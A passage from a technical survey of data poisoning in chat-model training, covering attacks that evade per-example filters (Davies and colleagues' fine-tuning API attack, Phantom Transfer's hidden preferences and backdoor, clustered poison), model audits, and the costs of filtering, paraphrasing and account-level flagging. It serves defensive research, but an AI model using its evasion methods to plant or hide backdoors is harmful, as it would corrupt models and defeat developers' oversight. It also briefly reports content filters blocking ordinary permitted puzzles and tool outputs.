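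The influence function fits reinforcement learning less well because it assumes a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses as it trains, and a prompt has no gradient until it has a response and a reward. To score a prompt, a company would have to keep every response from training, with its reward and preferably the weights at the time, and add up the effects of all the responses to that prompt. The total would still miss the prompt's indirect effects. If a poisoned prompt makes a false answer slightly more common early in training, the model will give that answer more often to other people's clean prompts later, and some of the damage will be counted in those prompts' scores.

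## Poisoned data without visible anomalies

Perplexity filters, outlier detectors and influence methods score each training example separately, and the company removes the examples with the worst scores. This works when the poisoned examples differ from clean ones. But in some poisoned datasets, every prompt and response could have come from an honest user, and the attack works by changing how often certain ordinary responses occur.

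### Signals that exist only across many examples

Suppose a model asked to name a hot drink answers "tea" or "coffee" with equal probability. An attacker supplies a batch of examples in which 60% of the answers are "tea". No answer in the batch is wrong or odd. A filter that checks one answer at a time can do no better than flag every "tea", which catches 60% of the poisoned examples and 50% of the clean ones.

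The same limit holds for any filter of this kind. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities of example $x$ in clean and poisoned data, and let $S$ be the set of examples that the filter flags. Then

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} = Q(S)-P(S) \le \tfrac12\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

For the hot drinks, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the two rates can never differ by more than ten percentage points.

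Counting works much better. In 1,000 clean answers, "tea" should appear about 500 times, give or take 16, so 600 would be a clear warning. But the company has to think of counting hot drinks, and it has to have the poisoned batch separate from other data. If the 1,000 poisoned answers are mixed into a million clean ones, they add about 100 to a total that varies by 500 by chance. Even a company that noticed the excess wouldn't know which answers to delete, because most of the poisoned "tea" answers would have been "tea" without the poisoning.

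Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that an attack can exploit this limit. They studied services that let customers upload examples and use a model fine-tuned on them. These services commonly rely on pointwise detection, the researchers' term for judging each training example or conversation separately. The attack used only permitted requests and responses that the original model might well have given. The model learned from a pattern across the examples.

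OpenAI's screening did not stop the attack, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of a set of forbidden multiple-choice questions in a form that looked harmless. Davies and colleagues also built a stricter monitor that flagged any conversation that broke OpenAI's rules or just looked suspicious. With this monitor, two versions of the attack still scored 96.7% and 82.0%, while two older attacks that used coded text fell to 16.4% and 34.4%. The researchers tested the monitor on conversations with the finished model, not on training data, but they expect similar results on the training examples because the two look alike.

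A chatbot user could not copy this attack directly, because the customer wrote both sides of every example and was the only person to use the resulting model. But the argument about pointwise detection still applies to a training pool. Davies and colleagues class their attack as a diffuse threat, a series of individually harmless actions that together cause serious harm, and note that finding such threats takes expensive auditing and tends to raise false alarms. They tested only detectors that judge examples one at a time, so their results don't show how well a filter that examines many examples together would work.

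### Poison that supplies its own neighbours

Outlier detectors compare each example with the rest of the pool, and an attacker who controls several examples can exploit this. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this on simple linear classifiers, including a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested attacks against five detectors, each removing the most unusual 5% of every category. Two measured an example's distance from its category's centre, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two categories' centres. The others used training loss, the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and how far an example lies outside the main directions in which the data varies. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a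 spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever detector was used. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

The attack placed the poisoned examples close together, so each had near neighbours. Training also pushed the classifier strongly to fit the whole group, which gave its members a low loss. The two detectors based on category centres are harder to shift with a few examples, so the attacker searched only among positions those detectors would accept. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the detectors, which suggests that testing a filter against attackers who ignore it is a poor measure of its strength.

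This attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is far more than a chatbot user would know. When the defender trained with a loss function or optimiser the attacker hadn't expected, the loss detector prevented much of the damage. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message. The experiment shows that one attack can evade several standard detectors, but not that such an attack would be easy to write as chat prompts.

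Koh and colleagues discuss, as a remedy, measuring distances only to examples that the company trusts, so that poisoned examples no longer count as each other's neighbours. They leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting clean examples that resemble nothing in it. In a chat pool, such clean examples would include those on most rare topics.

### A preference hidden in short answers

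Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted preferences in modern chat models using data that looks innocent. They built on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. For example, training on strings of numbers can make a model fond of owls if the model that wrote the numbers was fond of them. In the original work on subliminal learning, the effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, so it looked like a minor risk.

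In the new attack, a teacher model had hidden instructions to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom. It answered everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, in as few words as possible. The researchers deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for that target, such as "British" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for signs of the preference, and the researchers dropped any that scored above zero even once. A typical remaining answer was "A software intermediary", in reply to a question about what an API is.

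Student models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. The researchers asked each student roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and the students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, students named the target 51% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Stalin on OLMo-2 to 92% for Reagan on Gemma-3. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was about 37%, partly because that model produced no effective data in favour of Stalin. Students trained on similar short answers from a teacher without the instructions named the target at most 2% of the time.

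An attacker could not count on success with a chosen target. In another test, with 30 public figures and smaller datasets, the largest student's preference for 11 of them rose by at least ten percentage points. Its preference for Neil Armstrong rose by 54 points, while its preference for George Orwell did not rise.

### Filtering with full knowledge of the attack

Draganov and colleagues gave the defender unrealistic advantages. They ran a word-frequency filter, which flags examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. The basic version compared the data with ordinary Alpaca answers, and the informed version compared it with clean answers written in the same terse style. They also used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. The basic judge read up to 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and checked every example against the list. The informed judge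 received a description of the attack, including the target and the kinds of hint to look for.

To show that these filters work at all, the researchers also ran them on older kinds of poisoned data. One dataset contained an inserted trigger word, "BadMagick". Another contained facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona, and a third, built around Israeli dishes, was designed to teach a subtler behaviour.

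| Filter | Phantom Transfer examples flagged | Older poison flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | Trigger word 100% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | Hitler persona 100%, Israeli dishes 0% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | Trigger word 100% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | Hitler persona 100%, Israeli dishes 100% |

The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither flagged this poisoned data noticeably more often than clean data. The informed judge had little evidence to work with. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, it flagged one answer that gave "Tea. Rain." as two liquids and another that wrote the equation of a line as y = mx + c, the form taught in British schools.

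The judge failed partly because of how the attack was designed. The researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to delete anything it flagged as suspicious, so the judge was the same model checking answers it had already passed three times. A different judge might find more, but a real attacker can screen data in the same way, at least with any publicly available model.

The informed judge did much better on data modelled on Davies and colleagues' attack. Using GPT-5 and a full description of the code, it caught all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged none of 1,035 clean ones. The clean examples were plain multiple-choice questions in a different format from the poisoned ones, which made the test easier. Still, the result shows that a filter designed for a particular attack can easily detect it even when a general filter can't. Phantom Transfer mostly escaped both kinds of filter.

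Low detection rates matter only if the attack survives the filtering, so Draganov and colleagues retrained the students on what was left. They also tried paraphrasing, in which GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every answer and nobody has to find the poison. As a baseline, they removed a random tenth of the examples. The figures show how often each student named the target:

| Student | Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Paraphrased |
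|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The paper describes even the strongest of these reductions as marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan preference on GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24% and the Stalin preference on GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. Averaged over all four students and targets, the rate fell from 56% to 36%, which is still far above the rate after clean training. For the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate went up.

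Small differences in the table are probably noise, because each figure comes from a single training run. For example, GPT-4.1 named Stalin 16% of the time before any filtering and 33% of the time after a random tenth of the data was deleted, and the deletion itself is unlikely to explain that rise.

Four detectors based on representations did no better. The researchers turned each prompt and answer into an embedding and applied activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time:

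| Target | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

In the test most favourable to the defender, the researchers used thousands of labelled examples to train a classifier that sorted answers into five classes, one clean and one for each of the four targets. They then deleted every answer it did not label clean. The classifier was right 40% of the time on new examples, compared with 20% for guessing, so single answers do carry a weak trace of the preference. Filtering eliminated the Stalin preference on GPT-4.1 Mini and left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

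How strongly a text expresses a preference also poorly predicts its effect. In a separate experiment, Draganov and colleagues altered a teacher's internal activations to make it express the preference openly, and left its outputs unfiltered. One answer about visiting the zoo praised "the intricate beauty of God's creation". Students trained on this data mostly named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. The researchers found this confusing. They suggest that the covert signal may consist of subtle wording patterns that different models link to the target in pretraining, but they have not identified those patterns.

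### How far this applies to user prompts

The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* wrote the responses, which an ordinary chatbot user does not do. A hidden instruction shaped every response and was then removed from the data. If a chatbot user told the model to admire something, that instruction would normally be stored in the conversation, and a judge could read it as long as the company kept it with the training example. The attack is much better suited to cases where a company gets ready-made training data from a supplier or trains on the output of another company's model.

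The main datasets were also entirely poisoned. This makes the results for the four representation-based detectors almost meaningless for a chat pool, because those methods need a majority of clean data. The detectors also used embeddings from a general-purpose model, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures normally use activations from a model trained on the poisoned data.

The attack weakened when the poisoned answers were diluted with clean ones. In tests with Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. To reach the same 40% share in a pool of a million chats, an attacker would need 400,000 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found the opposite with their 250 documents. Both findings may be right, since clean data never contradicts what the model learns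 about a rare trigger, while clean answers to everyday prompts probably pull a general preference back towards normal.

The effect also depended on the training prompts. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time when the training prompts allowed less freedom. This kind of poison would therefore be more effective in a pool with many creative requests than in one full of arithmetic and spelling corrections.

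A backdoor version of the attack worked when half the dataset was clean. The model favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. The poisoned half is still far more data than an outside user could supply. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, not ratings or reinforcement learning, and did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data.

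### Questioning the trained model

If the data looks clean, a company can examine the model instead. Draganov and colleagues put four direct questions to models trained to favour Reagan, including "What's your favourite thing?" and one about loyalty. GPT-5 then judged whether something seemed wrong with the answers. They repeated this with the backdoored models:

| Model | Judged suspicious, standard attack | Judged suspicious, backdoor |
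|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questioning detected every standard attack but also raised false alarms in 30% of the tests on the clean model. The judge rarely identified what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its reports on GPT-4.1, 30% on Gemma-3 and none on the other two models. For the backdoored models, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism or identified a backdoor, which is unsurprising because the questions did not contain the trigger. The tests included only one clean model, so the other three models have no matching baseline.

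Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns, barely separated poisoned models from the clean one. With its default questions, the clean model scored 6.4 out of 10 for needing attention, and the standard poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8. When the researchers also supplied the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it, OLMo-2 raised suspicion every time and Gemma-3 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the clean model.

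### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An audit can be more systematic if the company still has the model from before the suspect training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) proposes such an audit for task-level poisoning, in which a model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing poetry. No special word triggers the behaviour, so an auditor has no trigger to reconstruct.

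The method starts with a list of 141 tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. Both versions of the model read the same text, and the auditor compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that they give to each possible next token $v$:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

$D$ is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Harmless training also changes a model's predictions, so the three tasks with the highest average $D$ go on to a second test. For each of these tasks, the auditor collects 90 responses from each model. The audit raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the later model's responses and in none of the earlier model's.

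Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task, which happened in 53 models. They identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models, including 45 of the 53 successful attacks, and a wrong task for one. They also flagged one of 30 clean models. When they skipped the ranking step and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

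One model had learned to mention Guatemala, which appeared in 87% of its verses. The audit can find this easily because the earlier model did not bring up Guatemala. Another model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, but the audit missed this because the earlier model also wrote about birds.

The same weakness would probably hide the insecure code of Hillel and colleagues, which worked well because the model could already write both secure and insecure code. *Phantom Transfer* would be difficult for a different reason. A preference for one country shows up when someone asks about favourite countries, so an auditor would need that question on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean.

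The main experiments used 20 kinds of task, but a model trained on user chats learns far more. With 40 or 100 harmless tasks in the training data, the audit named the right task for at most 2 of 12 poisoned models, down from 8 with 20 tasks. Sending ten tasks to the second test brought the figure back to 8, but generating responses took 3.3 times as much compute, and in the main experiments a shortlist of that length led to false alarms on three of eight clean models. When 1,000 general chat examples replaced the 20 tasks, the audit still named the right task for 8 of the 12 poisoned models. This result is more encouraging for a chat company, although a real update would involve many more chats.

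## The cost of false alarms and the handling of flagged prompts

Poisoned prompts are so rare in a large training pool that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean ones. Suppose a company has collected 10 million prompts and 250 of them are poisoned, which is about how many it took to plant a working backdoor in some experiments. A filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 248 poisoned prompts and about 100,000 clean ones. Its precision is about 0.25%, so a reviewer would read roughly 400 flagged prompts for each poisoned one.

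If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the pool, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this pool, $\pi$ is 0.000025. The table also uses a false positive rate of 6.3%, the average that Jain and colleagues measured for perplexity filters on whole prompts.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Poisoned prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | Precision | Poisoned prompts left in |
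|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 248 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 99% | 6.3% | 248 | 630,000 | 0.04% | 2 or 3 |
| 80% | 1% | 200 | 100,000 | 0.20% | 50 |
| 80% | 6.3% | 200 | 630,000 | 0.03% | 50 |

The false positive rate determines how much work the filter creates. If the true positive rate drops from 99% to 80%, the precision hardly changes, but about 20 times as much poison stays in the data. For half of the flagged prompts to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 40,000. Even Alon and Kamfonas's 26,000 clean test prompts would be too few to confirm a rate that low.

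An attacker who sends more poisoned prompts to make up for those the filter catches also becomes easier to notice. Getting 250 prompts past the filter that catches 99% of them takes 25,000 prompts, which raises the precision to about 20% at a false positive rate of 1%. Against the 80% filter, 1,250 prompts are enough, and the precision is only 1%.

### Whose prompts a filter flags

Perplexity filters raise more false alarms on very short messages, code, mathematics, misspelt English, unusual symbols and other languages, which all tend to score high. Shi and colleagues also list web addresses. Some one-word messages in Alon and Kamfonas's data, including "yes", "thanks", "continue" and "389", had no valid score, probably because each was a single token with nothing before it, which left GPT-2 nothing to predict. A filter that keeps only prompts scoring below the threshold would delete these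 messages, while one that deletes only prompts scoring above it would keep them.

Filters for harmful content can flag a much larger share of real chats than of tidy test sets. In *WildChat* (2024), a public log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages. It flagged 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat log, and 0.01% of the Alpaca instructions. A company that estimated its workload from Alpaca would expect about 1,000 flags in 10 million prompts, but at WildChat's rate it would get 605,000.

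The company's choice of filter also affects which users lose their prompts. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of the WildChat messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. That is about a third of the 10.4% or so flagged by at least one. Many of these flags were presumably correct, since the tools are designed to detect toxic text and WildChat contains plenty of it. But toxic text is seldom poison, so nearly all the flags would be false alarms for a company looking for poisoned prompts.

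### Dialects and regional English

The best evidence on whose writing is most affected by false alarms comes from pretraining data, which developers have long filtered for quality, sometimes by perplexity. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) compared how 16 automated filters score African American Language and White Mainstream English in a large collection of web text. The filters included classifiers, language models that rate quality and simple perplexity models. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the African American Language texts.

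This result is uncertain because the researchers identified the dialect with a classifier trained on tweets. When African American speakers checked a sample of texts it had selected from another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those with a classifier score of 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those scoring higher. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The comparison of filters used texts that the classifier scored at least 0.8, so the filters may partly have been penalising junk text. In a separate test on more reliable sources, most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. That is mildly encouraging for chat data, but the test had no matching transcripts of mainstream English.

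Lists of forbidden words can have a much larger effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the word list used to clean C4, a widely used collection of web pages, removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are also approximate because they come from the same kind of dialect classifier. A company that searched its pool for suspicious words could cause a similar imbalance.

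*AboutMe* (2024) gives more direct evidence about perplexity. The researchers used websites' "about" pages to identify who had made each site, then scored the sites with ten filters, one of which measured perplexity with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Removing the 10% of pages that scored worst on this filter removed 24% of those about women's fashion, 23% of those from online shops and 17% of those by jewellery designers. Keeping only the best-scoring 10% retained 24% of legal pages and 30% of those by law clerks. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly worse on average.

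The researchers read some of the pages in the heavily filtered topics and found many lists of product names and specifications. Such text has high perplexity because it contains few complete sentences, and many chat prompts are written the same way. Someone who pastes in a parts list and asks for the total is more likely to set off a perplexity filter than someone who writes a paragraph about contract law.

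### What the model loses

Losing a random 1% of a large pool would hardly matter, but a filter's losses tend to fall on particular groups. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million prompts are in Welsh and the filter flags 40% of them. The company loses 4,000 Welsh prompts, but the false positive rate for the whole pool rises by only about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who checks only the overall rate would not notice this loss, and the next model would have far fewer examples of how people ask for things in Welsh.

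There is some evidence that heavy filtering can reduce a model's abilities. *AboutMe* cites a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which discarding too much pretraining data with a quality filter made the trained model worse at some tasks. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be for user prompts, because the filter was designed to select polished writing rather than detect poisoned data, and pretraining uses much more data than later stages.

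Jailbreak attempts are a special case, because the company needs them for safety training. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions mixed with human-written harmful requests, each of which was answered with a refusal. In the best case, this reduced the model's compliance with new harmful requests from 95% to 89%. When the requests had GCG suffixes, compliance fell only from 96% to 95%. Training on ordinary hostile prompts therefore did little to teach the model to resist optimised ones.

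The researchers did not train on optimised prompts because creating one could take hours, even on several processors. A chat service may receive such prompts from its users. Shi and colleagues report that fine-tuning Gemini on examples of attacks made it harder to attack and did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. A company that deletes every prompt with a strange suffix would discard useful material for this kind of training.

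A jailbreak prompt is useful training data if the model refused it, because the example teaches refusal, but harmful if the model complied and the user clicked thumbs-up. The company can keep the prompt in both cases if it discards the rating and replaces a compliant response with a refusal. Jain and colleagues found that a model trained only on refusals soon refuses harmless requests too, so the company also has to mix in enough ordinary examples.

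### Live filters have different costs

Much of the research on false alarms concerns filters that protect a deployed model, where a false alarm denies a user an answer. Jain and colleagues called dropping one in ten harmless queries untenable, which is surely right for a live service. When a company filters training data, the user has already received an answer and loses nothing directly, so the company can tolerate a higher false positive rate.

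*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on the text that software tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and payment records. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs. In live use, a typical task involves three or four outputs and a single flag is enough to stop it, so ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Another detector labelled the message "Password updated" an attack with complete confidence.

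A live filter can also make a capable model look incompetent. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, reports that the provider's content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give its puzzles to Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1. GPT-6 Astra had no filter blocks on the same test.

People notice mistakes like these and can complain or rephrase the request, but nobody notices when a training filter drops a prompt. A company therefore has to look for the filter's mistakes itself, for example by reading a random sample of the dropped prompts from each language every month.

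### Dropping, reviewing or lowering the weight

Dropping every flagged prompt is the simplest policy. With the first filter in the table, it removes nearly all the poisoned data and 1% of the clean data. It works well for common topics, where plenty of similar prompts remain, but badly for rare topics.

Having people review the flagged prompts saves the clean ones, but at one minute each, 100,000 prompts would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. Reviewers who find only one poisoned prompt in 400 may also stop paying attention. Alon and Kamfonas mention this risk, which is known as alarm fatigue in research on hospital monitors. Even an attentive reviewer would miss some poisoned prompts, because a request to flip a coin, for example, looks harmless unless the reviewer checks which answer the user upvoted.

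A second filter can reduce the workload. Suppose a language model checks the 100,000 clean and 248 poisoned prompts, with a false positive rate of 1% again and a true positive rate of 90%. About 1,000 clean and 223 poisoned prompts remain for people to read, which raises the precision to 18%. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag half-finished code, the second will clear far fewer false alarms.

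A company can also keep flagged prompts but give them less weight in training. If each one counts a tenth as much as usual, and its effect on the model shrinks in proportion, the results are:

| True positive rate | Poison left, counted at full weight, if flagged prompts are dropped | Poison left, counted at full weight, if flagged prompts count a tenth | Prompts the attacker must send to get the effect of 250, if dropped | Prompts the attacker must send to get the effect of 250, if counted a tenth |
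|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 27 | 25,000 | 2,300 |
| 80% | 50 | 70 | 1,250 | 890 |

Lowering the weight of flagged prompts, instead of removing them, loses most of a strong filter's protection but much less of a weak one's. It therefore makes most sense for filters that miss a lot of poison anyway, since it keeps some value from the many clean prompts they flag. This reasoning assumes that a prompt's effect is proportional to its weight, which is only a rough guide because a model may learn a rare trigger from surprisingly little training.

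### Paraphrasing flagged prompts

An optimised suffix works only if the model receives nearly the exact tokens that the search found, so rewriting the prompt in other words can destroy it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests with GCG suffixes before passing them to three open models. The figures show how often each model complied:

| Model | Harmful request alone | With GCG suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
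|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. The suffix had little effect on Alpaca, which complied with nearly every request even without it. The compliance rate fell below the rate for requests without the suffix because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned an apology instead.

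Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. The researchers recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. With a false positive rate of 1%, the loss would then affect about one clean prompt in a hundred.

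An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can try to get around it. Jain and colleagues used the GCG search to find a prompt that made Llama-2 return a ten-token attack string unchanged when asked for a paraphrase. Such an attack would be harder against a paraphraser that the attacker cannot examine.

Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when they paraphrased emails before Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised them. Paraphrasing cut the gibberish attack's success rate from 84.4% to zero. Of the two readable attacks, Actor Critic's success rate fell from 97.6% to 1% and TAP's from 82.4% to 40%. A summary doesn't depend on exact wording, but the researchers warn that paraphrasing complicated prompts could lose important details.

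All of these tests used attacks on finished models. Paraphrasing the prompt in a training example creates a further problem, because the stored response answers the original prompt. Suppose a user pasted in a line of code and the model pointed out a missing bracket. If the paraphraser adds the bracket, training on the example teaches the model to report a mistake that isn't there. The company would need to generate a new response and discard the user's rating of the old one.

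Paraphrasing would also do little against poison whose effect comes from its meaning. A faithful rewrite of a coin-flip prompt is still a request for a coin flip, and in *Phantom Transfer* much of the planted preference survived a paraphrase of every answer. Paraphrasing is therefore best suited to the gibberish suffixes that a perplexity filter finds, though deleting them might work just as well.

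### Ignoring ratings and separating the data

If a company keeps a flagged prompt but ignores its rating, it removes the upvote that the coin-flip attack depends on. Wrongly flagging a clean prompt then does little harm, because the company can still use the prompt in reinforcement learning and score the new responses with a reward model it trusts. Ignoring ratings does not stop the prompt-only attack of Chen, Guo and colleagues, which relies on mistakes in the reward model instead of a dishonest rating.

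Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, propose a broader separation. They studied an attacker who adds examples to a public set of preference judgements that a company uses both to fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and to train the reward model. The attacker wants the model to mention a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative way. The poison made up 1% to 5% of the data. In each of three subsequent rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the company trained the model on the chosen responses.

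The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset, where success meant that mentions of the target rose over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses. For most of the positive targets, more than 95% of those responses mentioned the target. The two uses of the data strengthened each other, because the fine-tuned model generated more responses that mentioned the target and the reward model then ranked them higher.

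To test what happens when only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's responses. After fine-tuning and the first round, the reward model rarely chose a response that mentioned the target. It chose such responses often only when most of the candidates mentioned the target. The researchers therefore suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

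The test supports this idea but does not fully establish it, because the researchers never trained a model on the clean reward model's choices. The result may understate the benefit, since the responses in later rounds came from a model already trained using a poisoned reward model. In the test, the attacker also wrote the poisoned responses, which a chatbot user can't do.

When a company trains on user data, the prompts and the reward model's data have to come from different kinds of source. If paid annotators supply all the judgements for the reward model and users supply only prompts, a hostile user can't tamper with both datasets. Randomly assigning half of the accounts to each dataset wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker with 20 accounts would probably get about ten into each. Relying on annotators does mean that the company loses the information about its model that millions of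 users' ratings could provide.

Baumgärtner and colleagues consider separation more promising than detection. The poisoned responses were close in wording and meaning to the clean ones they were based on, so a filter would have little to detect.

### Grouping flags by account

A weak filter can become useful if the company counts flags by account. Suppose the 10 million prompts come from 100,000 accounts with 100 prompts each, and five accounts sent the 250 poisoned ones, 50 each. With a false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary account gets about one flag. If false alarms are independent, its chance of getting ten or more is about one in ten million, so the company would expect no innocent account to reach ten. A filter that catches only 30% of the poisoned prompts would still give each of the attacker's accounts about 15 flags. Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity in a similar way,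 to help identify malicious users instead of to accept or reject single prompts.

False alarms tend to cluster in particular accounts because people usually write in the same way. Someone who chats in Welsh might get 40 flags in 100 prompts. A company screening user prompts should therefore compare each account with others that use the same languages and send similar content. An attacker can spread poisoned prompts over 250 accounts so that each has at most one, although creating and maintaining that many accounts takes effort.

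Grouping conversations by user is practical without names. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), which cleaned up WildChat for other purposes, grouped conversations by hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the user's network address, and looked for users who repeatedly sent the same long stretches of text. The rule flagged 5,777 of about 98,000 users as scripted. A company that detaches prompts from accounts before training could keep such a scrambled label for the filter.

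The same work suggests that unusual accounts are common and mostly harmless. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for frequently repeated phrases removed 76% of the 1,016,665 English conversations in a larger version of WildChat, leaving 247,830. One user wrote so many stories about four video game characters that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excluded every conversation that mentioned any of them. That rule would also have removed other people's questions about those characters. With account labels, a company could instead limit the number of prompts it takes from each account. A limit of 20 would keep some of the fan's stories without letting them dominate the pool, and would reduce the number of poisoned prompts from the five attacking accounts from 250 to 100.

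### Choosing a threshold

Two numbers can guide the choice of threshold: how many prompts the company can review and how much poison it can tolerate. Suppose its reviewers can check 20,000 prompts in each training round. The company also wants at most 50 poisoned prompts to remain if an attacker sends 1,000. In a pool of 10 million, the first condition requires a false positive rate of at most 0.2%, and the second requires a true positive rate of at least 95%. The company then tests its filter at several thresholds, with these invented results:

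| False positive rate | True positive rate | Clean prompts flagged | Poison left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 0.2% | 75% | 20,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 90% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 96% | 500,000 | 40 |

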